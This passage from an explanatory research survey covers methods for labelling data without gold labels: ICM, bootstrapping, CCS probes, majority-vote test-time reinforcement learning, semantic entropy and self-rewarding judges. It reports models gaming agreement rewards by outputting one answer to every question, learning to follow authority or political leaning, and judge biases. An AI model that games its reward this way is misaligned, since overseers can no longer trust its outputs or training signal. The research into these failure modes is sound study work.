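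The other results don't depend on this leak. ICM's labels were also better for training than their accuracy alone would suggest. Wen and colleagues randomly changed some gold labels until they were only as accurate as ICM's. The model did substantially worse with these altered labels as examples. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, better fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's labels are less disruptive as training data, but their errors are also more likely to be systematic.

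For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues designed a faster version that finds the label the model is most confident about in each group of related examples and changes the others to be consistent with it. If that label is wrong, the method can change several correct labels to incorrect ones.

ICM was also tested on reward models. With 5,000 pairs of responses, a Claude 3.5 Haiku reward model did slightly better with labels from ICM than with Anthropic's high-quality human labels. The stronger Claude 4 Sonnet did better on average with human labels. An assistant trained without human labels matched one trained with them overall, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so a shared bias can't be fully ruled out.

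### How much the consistency rules contribute

When Wen and colleagues removed logical consistency from ICM, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, so the leaked information can't account for most of ICM's success there. On Alpaca, the same change almost always led the algorithm to give every example the same label. That labelling is right exactly half the time, because each Alpaca comparison appears once as "A is better" and once as "B is better."

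Across the tasks, removing the rules often left the best runs as accurate as before but made collapse more likely. Wen and colleagues therefore attribute most of ICM's success to mutual predictability. They suggest that it also captures looser connections that are hard to write as rules, such as the link between valuing honesty and disapproving of hacked tests.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of responses and therefore 2,000 claims to label. Requiring exactly one true claim in each pair can stop ICM's search from collapsing into marking everything true or everything false. But the rule still allows 2<sup>1000</sup> labellings, one for every possible set of preferences, so it can't determine which response in any pair is better.

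For GSM8K, the constraint is weaker still, because marking every solution false breaks no rule.

Mutual predictability also has limits, because it can find only ideas that the model already connects with the task. Wen and colleagues created pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and treated that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. Someone with this preference would have to describe it or provide some labels. Wen and colleagues therefore expect developers to keep writing task descriptions or constitutions, and to check that the model interprets them as intended.

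### Simpler methods that do almost as well

Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether the full algorithm was necessary, first by simply putting a few examples with random labels in the model's prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many with gold labels. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, but the examples still show the model what the task is and what form its answer should take.

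Next, they used the model's predictions as labels for the examples in a new prompt, collected new predictions and repeated the process, which they call *bootstrapping*. Combining bootstrapping with consistency rules closed 83–100% of the same gap. When they trained models on the resulting labels instead of putting them in a prompt, the combined method closed 91–99% of the gap between an untrained model and one trained on gold labels. The combined method doesn't calculate mutual predictability, but bootstrapping may increase it indirectly because the model predicts each new label from earlier ones.

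Consistency was one of the most useful parts of the researchers' method. On Alpaca and GSM8K, consistency alone was almost enough. When they made the model's first predictions consistent and trained on them, accuracy came close to that from training on gold labels.

The rule for Alpaca helps because it cancels one kind of systematic error. Suppose the model gives "A is better" a score of 1.5 and "B is better" a score of 0.5, and any score above 0 counts as true. Judged separately, both claims are true. But if the model adds 1 point to every claim because it tends to answer "true," the scores without that point would be 0.5 and −0.5. Marking only the higher-scoring claim as true removes the effect of the extra point. The rule would not remove a preference for longer responses, and neither does swapping the order of two answers.

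This fits with what Wen and colleagues found when they removed the rules. A model that leans towards "true" can mark every claim true, and comparing opposite claims prevents that.

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM. They ran it on 256 Alpaca examples, using the published code and settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the run finished. On the blog-post task, it reached about 65% and fell to about 60%. Other researchers reported similar problems. Stopping the search at its best point would require gold labels, which a developer who needed ICM would not have.

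The original comparison may also have understated the model's accuracy without ICM. The prompts ended with an unnecessary space, which makes Llama models more likely to predict a number than "True" or "False." Removing the space slightly improved accuracy when the prompt contained no examples, and helped more when it included examples with random labels.

Increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy with gold labels by around 10 percentage points. The methods without gold labels gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues think that a small training set mainly helps the model use what it already knows, while a large one can teach it something new. Labels based on the model's own beliefs are much less useful for teaching it something new.

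### When another feature is more prominent than truth

These tasks were unusually favourable because roughly half of the examples were true, every question had a right answer, and no feature was more prominent to the model than the one the researchers wanted. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) removed these advantages in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested bootstrapping, CCS, PCA and several related methods, mostly on a small Llama model. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it produces similarly accurate labels with much less compute.

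In their first test, the researchers gave the model a maths problem with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added a sentence saying that a professor favoured one of the two answers, which they chose at random, so the professor's view contained no information about which was right. Adding this sentence lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the model gives more weight to a person's opinion than to punctuation or grammar.

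A consistency check can't catch this mistake. The professor favours exactly one solution to each problem, so labels that match the professor's choices never mark both solutions correct or both wrong. A model trained on them could learn to agree with authority figures while satisfying the consistency constraint every time.

Adding a professor to the prompt is artificial, but the methods made similar errors on LIAR, a natural dataset of statements by politicians and other public figures. Each statement has one label for whether it is accurate and another for whether it is left-wing, and the two sets of labels are uncorrelated. With a prompt about political leaning, every method mostly predicted political leaning. With a prompt about factual correctness, almost every method still matched the political labels better than the factual ones. The exceptions were methods that combined many PCA directions.

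The same happened with comments from news sites. When the task was to identify sexually explicit comments, every method except bootstrapping matched the labels for toxic comments about as well as the labels for explicit ones, or better. Clear instructions were often not enough to direct the methods to the right feature.

In these cases, the labels can be consistent answers to a different question from the one in the prompt. "This statement is left-wing" and "this statement is not left-wing" satisfy the negation rule just as well as "this statement is accurate" and "this statement is not accurate," because the rule doesn't check which question the labels answer.

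The researchers also varied the share of correct solutions in the training data, since a developer without gold labels wouldn't know that share. They expected CCS and PCA to do poorly if the solutions were all correct or all wrong. Every "Yes" text would then have the same truth value, so subtracting the average activations would tend to remove the information about truth along with the effect of the word "Yes." Both methods did get much worse when all the solutions were correct. But when all of them were wrong, both did as well as with balanced data or better.

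### Confident answers to questions without a factual answer

Some questions have no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims about what governments or societies should do. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the political claims scores in between.

They measured how much of the variation in the scores came from the maths solutions. The figure would be 100% if the maths solutions had widely spread scores and every political claim had the same score in the middle. It would be 50% if the scores for maths and politics had the same distribution. None of the methods that worked without gold labels for the task reached 60%, although some were good at ranking correct maths solutions above incorrect ones. Their scores for political claims were about as confident as those for arithmetic.

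The methods failed in different ways. CCS mainly learned to separate maths from politics, a consistent yes-or-no feature unrelated to truth. Bootstrapping treated political claims as if they were factual. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the study, adds that bootstrapping came to label all the politically liberal answers as correct.

Requiring the model to reject the opposite of each claim wouldn't help here. A model that marks "taxes should be higher" as true and "taxes should not be higher" as false is consistent, and so is a model that does the reverse. The rule accepts either answer but doesn't let the model leave the question open, and the confidence term in CCS discourages probabilities near 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that mixing school maths with political values is unrealistic, but a real dataset could easily contain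 questions that are too vague or difficult for the model to answer.

### Two partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues added gold labels from an easier task. They trained a probe to minimise the CCS loss on the difficult questions while also correctly classifying simple claims that one number was larger than another. The easy claims should steer the probe towards truth and away from features such as political leaning, provided the model represents truth similarly in both tasks.

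They also tried combining many probes, in the hope that some would detect truth even if the most prominent feature was something else. One version gave each probe a vote and reversed the votes of any probe that disagreed with the group more than half the time. Another gave more weight to the probes that did best on the easy task.

Both ideas sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Combinations of PCA directions mostly distinguished accuracy from political leaning in the LIAR dataset, but did not distinguish explicit comments from toxic ones.

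Adjusting the activations did not solve the problem either. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting them into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average from the activations in it, which should remove a prominent feature that distinguishes the clusters. When Canavan and colleagues tried this on the maths problems with the professor's opinion, accuracy did not improve noticeably.

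They did not test consistency rules richer than those in CCS and bootstrapping, so their results don't show how much such rules could help. For example, a rule connecting each political statement to the statistics it cites might expose labels that follow political leaning, as long as the model reported the statistics accurately.

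## Majority votes over a model's own answers

The methods in the last section compare a model's labels for different claims. A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. Several training methods reward agreement among those answers, as R-Zero does, but they use existing questions instead of generating new ones.

### Training on the vote

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version *test-time reinforcement learning*, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without the gold labels. For each question, one round of training works like this:

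1. The model writes 64 answers, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. A program extracts the final result from each answer and counts how often each result appears.
3. The most common result becomes the majority-vote label.
4. The system keeps 32 of the answers and gives each a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely.

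The adjusted model then votes again, so the labels can change from round to round.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) use the same reward in a method they call *self-rewarded training*. Their model answers each question 32 times and trains on all the answers. They mostly trained it on one collection of maths problems and tested it on others, which shows whether any improvement carries over to other problems.

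### Why it helps at first

A majority vote over a model's answers is often more accurate than a typical single answer. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time and gives no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time. With 64 votes, the right answer nearly always gets the most, so a model that is usually wrong can still produce a correct label to learn from.

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, on four sets of test questions in turn. AIME and AMC are maths competitions, MATH-500 is a broader set of maths problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer.

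| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, training on majority votes worked almost as well as training on the gold labels for the same questions. After training, a smaller model's single answers on AMC were more than 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority vote had been before training. A model can surpass its original vote because the labels improve as it trains. What it learns from one problem can help it with another, which makes its next vote more accurate.

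Some of the improvement may come from the model finishing more of its answers rather than reasoning better. On the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale in MATH-500, the smaller model's answers shrank from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 71%. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so many of the early answers may have been cut off before reaching a result. On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only from 22% to 39%.

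The method can help even when many labels are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit." Suppose the right answer is 12, and ten attempts give 7 three times, 12 once and six other numbers once each. The label is 7, which is wrong, but the six attempts that gave other wrong numbers still correctly get a reward of 0.

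The 92% makes the signal look better than it is, though. In this example, six of the ten rewards are right, but training makes only the three 7s more likely. When scattered wrong answers correctly go unrewarded, the model still doesn't learn which answer to give instead.

Shafayat and colleagues also found that accuracy on problems outside the training set rose early, roughly doubling at its peak. On two of three training sets, that peak matched the result of training on gold labels. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy reached about 75% of the final performance with gold labels.

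*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards based on a model's agreement with itself or on its confidence, and finds that all of them sharpen what the model already tends to do. An answer that was somewhat more common than the others becomes much more common. Training on these rewards therefore helps when the model's most common answers are mostly right and does harm when they are mostly wrong.

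### Two sources of wrong labels

A majority-vote label can be wrong because the model usually gives the wrong answer, or because the sampled answers happened to be unrepresentative. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes for questions with two possible answers.

The *population majority* is the answer that would win if the model answered infinitely many times. Let V be the probability that a vote of m answers picks the other answer. The label chosen by that vote is wrong with probability V if the population majority is right, and with probability 1 − V if the population majority is wrong, because then only an unrepresentative sample can produce the right label.

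If the model answers correctly with probability ρ and its attempts are independent, then

V ≤ e<sup>−2m(ρ − ½)²</sup>

so V shrinks quickly as the number of answers grows, as long as ρ isn't ½. The formula gives only an upper limit. With 15 answers and ρ at 0.6, the limit is 74%, but the exact value of V is 21%.

| Answers in the vote | Upper limit on V | Wrong labels if the model is right 60% of the time | Wrong labels if the model is right 40% of the time |
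|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 40% | 60% |
| 15 | 74% | 21% | 79% |
| 51 | 36% | 7% | 93% |
| 101 | 13% | 2% | 98% |

Sampling more answers therefore improves the labels in one column and makes them worse in the other. A developer can't tell from the votes which column a question belongs to, because a nine-to-six vote looks the same whether the nine are right or wrong. For this reason, Wang and colleagues conclude that a wrong population majority generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

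Most datasets contain some questions the model usually gets right and some it usually gets wrong. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. With a majority vote over 15 answers to each question, 39% of the labels are wrong, and 61% of those wrong labels are on questions the model usually gets wrong. With 101 answers, 31% of the labels are wrong, and 95% of those are on such questions. The extra answers remove most of the random errors but leave the systematic ones.

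When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with far less than half of the votes. But if a model gives the right answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote will usually produce the wrong label.

### How a wrong majority reinforces itself

Each round of training changes the model that produces the next vote. Suppose the vote always picks the model's majority answer, and each round doubles the odds of that answer. A model that starts out right 60% of the time is right 75% of the time after one round, then 86%, then 92%. A model that starts at 40% falls to 25%, then 14%, then 8%. In both cases, the share of answers that agree with the majority rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and 92%. A developer who tracks only agreement would think both models were learning equally well.

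This loop can also turn a random error into a systematic one. Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time, but an unrepresentative vote produces the wrong label. If training on that label doubles the odds of the wrong answer, the model will be right only 43% of the time. It now gives the wrong answer more than half the time, so collecting more votes in the next round would make the mistake more likely to continue. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer can gain votes round after round, and uses outside tools to correct it.

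Wang and colleagues observed the same process in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general model, as it trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Nearly all of its majority-vote labels were wrong throughout training. The average share of answers that agreed with the label rose towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

The model scored only 0.8% before training, so its accuracy could not fall much. Test-time reinforcement learning caused a larger drop for the same model on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, from 39.5% to 10.9%. On MATH-500, it raised the model's accuracy from 50.7% to 62.3%.

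The method collapsed completely in 3 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark that Wang and colleagues tried. A method that rewards the model's confidence directly collapsed in 11. Their method collapsed in 2, and matched or beat the best of the earlier methods in 24. It makes more cautious updates when a vote is less decisive, which limits the damage when the sampled answers don't reflect the model's usual ones. It doesn't address cases where the model's most common answer is wrong. Both of its collapses were on AIME 2025, with models that had almost no correct answers to learn from.

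The method also stores a model's answers to a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote contradicts them, the model trains on the stored answers instead. This raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, presumably by protecting more right answers than wrong ones. If the answers all agreed but were wrong, the rule would protect the mistake.

### Collapse to one answer for every question

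Rewarding agreement can also make a model fail questions it used to get right. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on DAPO, its accuracy on other problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. Its reward jumped at the same time, because it had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

Giving every question the same answer is a degenerate labelling that earns the highest possible reward. If a model always answers "5", all 32 attempts at a question agree, the label is "5" and every attempt matches it. Learning to solve the problems could earn the same reward, but repeating one answer is easier to learn when the problems are hard. The training algorithm worked as designed, because the reward does not depend on the question.

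Shafayat and colleagues saw no such fall in accuracy when they trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model quickly settled on one answer to each problem. Once all the answers to a problem agree, they receive the same reward, so training on that problem stops changing the model. A large dataset keeps supplying new problems on which the answers still differ, so training keeps pushing the model towards a shortcut that works for all of them.

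He et al. also found that small datasets can prevent collapse, even when the model's initial majority answers are all wrong. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's failure on AIME 2025 shows that a small dataset isn't always enough. On larger datasets, accuracy rose and then fell with every reward of this type that He et al. tested. How soon it fell depended mainly on how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy at the start, rather than on the details of the method.

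### Stopping early, fixing the labels and choosing easier questions

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used the gold labels for those problems to monitor accuracy. Accuracy on several other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so the small labelled set was enough to choose a good stopping point for all of them. Early stopping preserves the model as it was before the collapse, but it doesn't correct labels that were already wrong.

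A second remedy is to take all the labels from the original model's majority votes and keep them fixed during training. This made training much more stable, and the model performed about as well as it did with labels that changed. Answering "5" to every question no longer earns a high reward, because the fixed labels differ from question to question. But if the original model's majority answer was wrong, training still rewards that answer every time.

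The researchers also tried training on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose these problems either by how often the original model solved them, which requires gold labels, or by how large the majority was, which doesn't. With either method, accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and reached about the same level as training on all of DAPO with gold labels.

Choosing problems by the size of the majority removes those with the most scattered votes and least reliable labels. It keeps any problem to which the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, because that produces a large majority, just as an easy question does. Choosing by the original model's success rate would remove the problems it consistently gets wrong.

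### Correct answers that disappear during training

Rising average accuracy can hide problems on which a model is getting worse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem separately across three models and two benchmarks. The models could solve 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. They became less accurate on 21.6%, which they could initially solve, and learned to solve only 0.7%.

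The results varied greatly between models. On MATH-500, 53.8% of the problems got worse for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, compared with only 0.8% for the stronger Qwen3-4B.

The figures for Llama are hard to reconcile with its overall score. Accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on the problems that got worse and improved on almost no others, so average accuracy should have fallen by about 34 points. But the model's reported score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures must come from different points in training or different ways of sampling answers, so the true amount of damage is uncertain.

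On problems that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes early in training but almost none by the final third. Lin and colleagues call the period before the correct answer disappears from the model's samples the *correct-answer extinction window*. Few problems recovered after this window closed, because a correct answer that no longer appears can't be rewarded.

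They look for this window by measuring the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next, which requires no gold labels. The flip rate rises while the majority shifts between answers and drops when one becomes dominant, usually before accuracy visibly falls. But it also drops when the dominant answer is correct, so a drop can indicate that a label is settling, but not whether it is right.

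The TTRL-Guard method uses each problem's flip rate in three ways. It reduces the reward when a problem's label keeps changing. It also gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes, so that a correct one can survive longer. Finally, it skips some updates on problems that once had competing answers but now have a strong majority.

| Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks | Before training | Ordinary voting | TTRL-Guard |
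|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

Lin and colleagues say that the method works best when the model starts out right about 30–70% of the time. Below that range, the model's sampled answers may not include a correct minority to preserve. The method can slow the spread of a wrong answer while another answer still gets many votes. If a wrong answer dominates from the first vote, the label never changes. TTRL-Guard slightly reduces the reward for answers that dominate in this way, but this also reduces the reward for correct answers to easy questions that the model always gets right.

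### Abstaining when the votes are spread

A developer can also refuse to label a question when the vote isn't decisive. Ordinary voting produces a label even if the winning answer has only a small share of the votes, and a common training algorithm makes this worse. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer's reward with the average for the same question and divides the difference by the spread of the rewards. If a fraction f of the answers receive a reward of 1, the push towards each of them is

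√((1 − f)/f)

The push from each answer that matches the label is 2 when 20% of the answers match and 0.5 when 80% match. Multiplying this by the share of answers that match gives a total push towards the label of 0.4 in both cases, so the model learns as much from a weak majority as from a strong one.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, accept a majority-vote label only if the winning answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next one by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 answers, the winner needs at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five. If no answer qualifies, the system doesn't reward any of them as correct.

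The system can still mark some answers as wrong. It penalises an answer if it got less than 12.5% of the votes and the model's word-by-word uncertainty while writing it was above average. The second condition is meant to protect answers that are rare but right. On AMC, almost all the answers it marked as wrong were in fact wrong.

With 32 votes per question, this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 to 26.9%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary voting. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, reached 8.4%, compared with 2.6%. The smaller model's score fell to 3.9% without the voting thresholds and to 1.2% without the penalties for unlikely answers. Abstaining from weak labels seems to work best when the model can still learn from the rejected votes.

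Abstaining can hurt accuracy when it removes too many correct labels. On Minerva, a set of physics-based maths problems, the smaller model scored 29.5% with this method and 31.6% with ordinary voting. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited physics knowledge, which meant that its answers agreed on too few problems. It also wrote correct answers with different rounding or in different forms, which split their votes. The thresholds then left few positive examples for training.

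The thresholds can't detect a popular wrong answer. In the earlier example with two possible answers and 15 votes, they reject only eight-to-seven splits, about 30% of cases. For the model that is right 60% of the time, this lowers the share of wrong labels from 21% to 13%. For the model that is right 40% of the time, the share rises from 79% to 87%, because the rejected splits were the ones most likely to have produced the right label.

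### Semantic entropy

The same idea can help detect errors in answers written as full sentences, which are harder to count as votes because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Paris" and "It's Paris". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group answers by meaning before measuring disagreement. They put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which they check using a language model or a smaller program built for this purpose.

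*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the answers are spread across these groups:

SE = −Σ<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub> log p<sub>c</sub>

where p<sub>c</sub> is the probability that an answer belongs to group c. The simplest version estimates it by the share of sampled answers in that group. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two, it is about 1.03, using natural logarithms. A developer can treat high entropy as a warning and decline to use the answer.

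Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using ten answers per question. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version that treated different wordings as different answers.

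Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model tries again. For example, a model asked which protein a cancer drug targets sometimes gave the right name and sometimes a similar but wrong one. They exclude errors that a model repeats because it learned a common misconception, lies in pursuit of a reward or reasons in a systematically faulty way. Semantic entropy can therefore show that a majority vote is unstable, but not that the population majority is wrong.

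Later researchers measured how much this exclusion matters. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer that the model repeats, with the same meaning, in 15 further samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for other errors but only 0.46 for these, slightly worse than guessing. The low score largely follows from the definition, because samples that all mean the same thing have an entropy close to zero, while samples for a correct answer sometimes have a higher one.

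On some tasks, models very often give the same wrong answer every time they are sampled. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the cases in which every sampled answer had the same meaning were wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy scored only 0.58 on TruthfulQA because the models often repeated common misconceptions with confidence.

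*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found that self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became more common as models grew, and that written reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent. On GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time when more than 80% of its answers agreed.

Unlucky sampling alone doesn't explain these errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people separately ran the same questions with different prompts. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every person's run on 28% of the GPQA cases. A few of the questions seem ambiguous or have wrong gold labels, so the model's true rate of confident errors is probably somewhat lower.

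Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. The model tended to avoid option D whatever answer it contained, and accuracy dropped when the researchers shuffled the options. Like swapping the order of two answers shown to a judge model, shuffling the options before each attempt would expose this preference but not a false belief about the subject.

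## Order constraints on preference labels in self-rewarding and constitutional training

Majority voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers, or at least group by meaning. Two good replies to a question about preparing for a job interview will rarely match, so developers train on preferences between replies instead. Although no program can compute the correct preference, one can check whether a judge model's preferences are consistent. If the judge ranks reply A above B and B above C, it should not rank C above A.

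### The self-rewarding loop

Yuan and colleagues built their self-rewarding system on Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. After some initial training on human-made examples, each round works like this:

1. A separate model, which stays fixed, writes new prompts in the style of a few examples.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise.
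4. The system pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, or drops the prompt if they tie.
5. A training method called *direct preference optimization* makes the model more likely to write the winner relative to the loser.

The second version of the model trained on 3,964 pairs from the first, and the third trained on 6,942 pairs from the second.

People influenced the judge more than these steps suggest. The model wrote its own grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers as people had. The grading instructions also affected how often the model agreed with people. Before it was trained as a judge, it ordered 65.1% of pairs as people did when told to add up points, but only 26.6% when told to choose from a list of quality levels. The second figure is worse than guessing, probably because the model gave many answers the same score.

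GPT-4 preferred the second version's answers to the first's in 55.5% of comparisons and preferred the first's in 11.7%, with ties in the rest. The third version beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. Agreement between the model's judgments and human rankings also rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over the three versions.

However, the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also favoured the later versions, but length can sway people too.

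### Critique, revision and judgment under a constitution

Constitutional training, as Bai and colleagues first described it, has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt that invites a harmful reply. It then receives a randomly chosen principle, criticises its answer in light of that principle and rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the revised answers become training examples.

In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge model chooses between them according to one randomly chosen principle. The label is the probability the judge gives to each answer, such as 70% and 30%. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were often close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers limited them to 40–60%. A separate reward model learns from these labels and stays fixed while it is used to train the main model, whereas the judge in the self-rewarding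 loop changes every round.

Choosing a principle at random for each comparison can produce a cycle even when every verdict is right. Suppose three answers rank A, B, C from best to worst on honesty, and B, C, A on kindness. The judge picks A over B on honesty, B over C on either principle, and C over A on kindness, which forms a cycle. A cycle therefore shows that at least one verdict is wrong only when the judge applied the same standard to every comparison.

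Claude now ranks responses under Anthropic's newer constitution. A judge that applied the whole document to every comparison would avoid cycles caused by switching principles, but it would have to weigh honesty against kindness itself and might weigh them differently each time.

### Four checks on a judge

The simplest check swaps the order of the two answers and requires the judge to prefer the same one. A second looks for preference cycles among three answers, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. A third has the judge score each answer separately and requires the higher-scoring answer to win a direct comparison.

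The fourth compares the judge's verdict with the preference implied by the trained model's own probabilities. Direct preference optimization treats the change in an answer's probability as a kind of score:

r(y) = log π(y) − log π<sub>0</sub>(y)

where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y, and π<sub>0</sub>(y) is the probability from a reference model, often an earlier version of the same one. If training doubles the probability of answer A and halves that of B, the model implicitly prefers A. The check fails if the same model picks B when it acts as the judge.

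The table shows how three bad judges would do on the first three checks, assuming they never declare a tie and see the answers in random order.

| | Tosses a coin | Always picks the first answer | Always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes after a swap | Half the time | Always | Never |
| Three answers form a cycle | A quarter of the time | A quarter of the time | Never |
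| Scores contradict choices | Half the time | Half the time | Never, if the scores also follow length |

The three pairwise comparisons among three answers have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so a judge that picks at random produces a cycle a quarter of the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer never produces a cycle, even if the shortest answer is always the best.

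Any judge that ranks answers by a single number passes the first two checks, swapping answers and looking for cycles, whatever the number measures. The judge in the self-rewarding loop scores each answer separately, so these checks would not catch its errors.

For a judge that makes independent errors, the cycle rate has a simple formula. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability e. A cycle appears if its verdict on A and C is the only wrong one or the only right one, which happens with probability

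e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% produces cycles in 9% of triples, and an error rate of 20% produces them in 16%.

Discarding the cycles helps only a little. At an error rate of 20%, it raises the share of correct verdicts from 80% to 84%, and 60% of the discarded verdicts are correct.

### How often judge models break the rules

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges. Each judge compared three language models' answers to the same instructions, seeing every pair in both orders. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo produced cycles on 21–23% in both cases, not much below the rate expected from coin tosses. If its errors were independent, about a third of its verdicts would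 be wrong.

Many of these cycles come from position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts depended on which answer came first. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles when none of its verdicts depended on the order. Xu and colleagues suggest that it judges different pairs by different criteria, which can produce a cycle among similar answers.

Adding a checklist of criteria to the judge's prompt slightly reduced the number of cycles. Asking the judge to reason in writing reduced position bias but produced more cycles, and letting it declare ties increased both.

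Conflicts between scores and choices are more common than cycles. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), they affected 23% to 37% of pairs, depending on the judge. One cause is that a five-point scale is coarse. Two answers may both get a 4 even though the judge nearly gave one a 5 and the other a 3.

TrustJudge therefore has the judge score out of 100 and averages the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. For direct comparisons, it adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders and picks the most likely verdict. The usual method records a tie whenever the two orders disagree. The table compares the usual methods with TrustJudge.

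| Judge | Scores contradict choices | Sets of four answers that break transitivity | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% | 72.1% → 78.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% | 75.7% → 81.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% | 80.4% → 81.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% | 78.7% → 81.5% |

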